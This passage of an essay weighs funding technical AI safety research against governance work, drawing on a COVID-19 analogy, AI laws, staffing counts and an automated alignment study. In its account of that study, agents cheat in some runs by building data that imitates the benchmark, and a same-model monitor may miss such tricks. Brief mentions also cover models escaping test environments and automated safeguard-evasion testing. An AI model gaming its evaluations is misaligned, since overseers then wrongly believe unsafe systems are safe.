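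In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators less access than they promised. He thinks the companies are restricting access mainly to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that required risk reports would change much, because a company that wanted to could comply only on paper.

Illinois went further than the accord. The governor signed the state's law on 6 July, Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The law requires an annual independent audit of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. It is aimed at the most advanced models, those that generate more than $500 million a year, CBS News reports in *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov.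 JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

Congress could cancel those audits before they begin. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, though her office had not released the full text. At a debate on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

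There is therefore a strong case that binding rules are needed, but a weaker one that more money for institutional work would produce them. Whether they are adopted depends largely on elections and on Congress, which funders of policy research influence only a little.

### Work that joins the two

Some of the most useful pandemic preparation was both technical and institutional. Warp Speed ordered vaccine doses before the trials had finished, which rewarded companies for solving a technical problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed mainly by the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, is trying something similar for AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies before they deploy new models. The inspectors would look for risks such as models escaping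 their test environments.

Test capacity is another example, because a legal requirement to test models achieves little without people able to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit each frontier model to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If CAISI could test four models in the time allowed and companies submitted ten, six would be released without a completed test.

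CAISI was small in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives guesses of about 10 people working on AI safety there and about 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Governments and companies can also agree in advance how they will respond to a warning sign. WHO's emergency declaration in January 2020 did not commit them to any particular measure. In AI, the research group METR proposed in 2023 that developers publish the level of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. Anthropic's change of policy shows how easily a company can withdraw a trigger it set for itself.

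Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, so that a cautious company does not lose ground to a careless one. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Researchers would have to find out whether perplexity is related to how dangerous a model is at all, and governments or rival companies would have to enforce the thresholds.

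Preparation can also reduce the damage when prevention fails. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments both impose duties on developers and invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that AI would cause 100 serious failures without precautions. Existing safety methods would prevent 20 of them if every developer used them, but developers apply the methods to half of the systems that need them. A funder has $100 million. Improving the methods enough to prevent one more failure at full use costs $20 million, and raising the share of these systems that use the methods by one percentage point costs $10 million.

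Developers prevent 10 failures if the factors multiply (100 × 0.2 × 0.5) and 20 if only the weakest factor counts. The table also shows the opposite case, in which methods score 60 and use scores 30. All these numbers are invented.

| Failures prevented, out of 100 | Methods lag, factors multiply | Methods lag, weakest counts | Use lags, factors multiply | Use lags, weakest counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
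| No new spending | 10.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| All on technical work | 12.5 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 30.0 |
| All on institutional work | 12.0 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Half on each | 12.4 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| All on technical work, at half the price | 15.0 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |

When methods lag and the factors multiply, technical work is only slightly better than institutional work. Institutional work improves a score that is already fairly high, but it is cheaper. When methods lag and only the weakest factor counts, spending on institutions achieves nothing until methods catch up. When use lags, institutional work is better in both models, even if technical work costs half as much.

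In the multiplying model, a small amount of money achieves more on the side where the score times the price of raising it one point is lower. In the first case, that product is 400 for methods and 500 for use, so technical work is the better buy.

Neither model includes the possibility that a government stops a dangerous system from being built. A rule that stopped a tenth of these systems would prevent about 10 failures even if safety methods did not work at all. Institutional work is therefore worth most when good methods exist but developers ignore them, and when no good method is expected soon.

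Delay is most useful between those extremes. If researchers have a 50% chance of solving a problem in any given year, six more weeks raise their chance of solving it in time by up to 8 percentage points. If their chance is 10% a year, six weeks add only about 1 point. A delay like Anthropic's is much more useful if the company is close to fixing the problem it is worried about.

### How much money and how many people

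*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best-known count of the field's staff, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author guessed a number for each organisation after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. Part of the reported growth comes from including more organisations in the count. One reader inferred from earlier revisions that the technical count might be too low by 50% to 100%.

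If progress on each side is proportional to the logarithm of its staff size, and both sides matter equally, the next person adds 1/600 on the technical side and 1/500 on the policy side. A new policy researcher would then be worth 20% more than a new technical one, or 2.4 times as much if the technical side actually has 1,200 people. But these ratios assume equally able hires, so they would mislead a funder choosing between an exceptional scientist and a mediocre lobbyist.

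The funding figures are no more certain. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training new people, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

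Manifund lists 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. The totals leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own staff.

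The figures from Manifund and Coefficient Giving don't divide AI safety funding between technical work and governance. Manifund puts Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million, $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and training. The difference doesn't measure spending on governance, because Manifund's number comes from a public database that omits some grants, and it also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

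Money is probably no longer the main limit. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own growth depends on hiring. If so, another $100 million might mostly raise salaries in the short run, just as extra money for vaccine factories might have raised the price of glass vials.

### Automated alignment research

AI systems may ease the shortage of technical researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

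The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour a method closed, averaged across several benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score 60% (√(0.9 × 0.4)). A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by mastering a single test. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

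The best methods reduced all ten problems on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers had proposed ideas for. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors, while one person working up to the eight-hour limit would cost $1,200.

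Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. The researchers also excluded the 2.4% of the agents' runs in which they found cheating, such as building training data that imitated the benchmark. The monitor that approved each method was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks it was prone to itself.

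A second result supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The company wanted the system to match the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in its reward programme. It declared this goal met in October, almost three months early, based on its own assessment.

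Both successes were on problems where a program or a judge could tell whether an attempt had worked, much as Pfizer could count infections. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research lack such a check. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe an unsafe system was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

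How cheap automated research changes the balance therefore depends on whether success can be measured. Methods should improve quickly on problems with good benchmarks, and getting developers to use those methods will become the constraint. The agents help much less when nobody can measure success, and human researchers are still needed to work out what to measure.

### Whether the pandemic can guide the choice

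Comparing countries can show what better government achieved against COVID-19, but not how often scientists will develop a vaccine in time, because every country waited for the same vaccines. The coronavirus turned out to be a good target for vaccines, whereas four decades of research have not produced a licensed HIV vaccine. Technology would have looked far less decisive in a pandemic caused by a virus as hard to vaccinate against as HIV.

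Congo's 2026 Ebola epidemic is a partial second case. Vaccine manufacturing was fast, but the main trial started late, partly because nobody had funded a small safety trial in advance. This supports spending on preparation that joins technical and institutional work, but gives little guidance on how to divide the rest between the two.

Even a funder who knew the right split could not easily move people to match it. Someone who has spent ten years studying neural networks may be bad at drafting laws. People can move more easily between similar jobs. Anthropic has shifted dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Together, they outnumber the company's 40 technical safety staff in the 2025 count by more than two to one.

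Organisations that do one kind of work can also add the other. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced that the research group would grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers and start a technical governance division. The choice between the two matters most for newcomers. If the staff counts are roughly right, well over half of the people in AI safety in 2025 had joined since 2022.

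Some technical safety work is useful only once a rule requires it, which is a reason to fund work on the rule as well. But a safety method that also improves a product can spread without a rule. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become standard practice. Companies adopted it without a legal requirement because it made chatbots more useful to customers. Many of the methods that Chen's agents found could spread the same way, since they take few resources and leave a model's other abilities largely intact. A 14-day wait before using a new model for research is less likely to spread without a rule, because a competitor that skips it gains two weeks.
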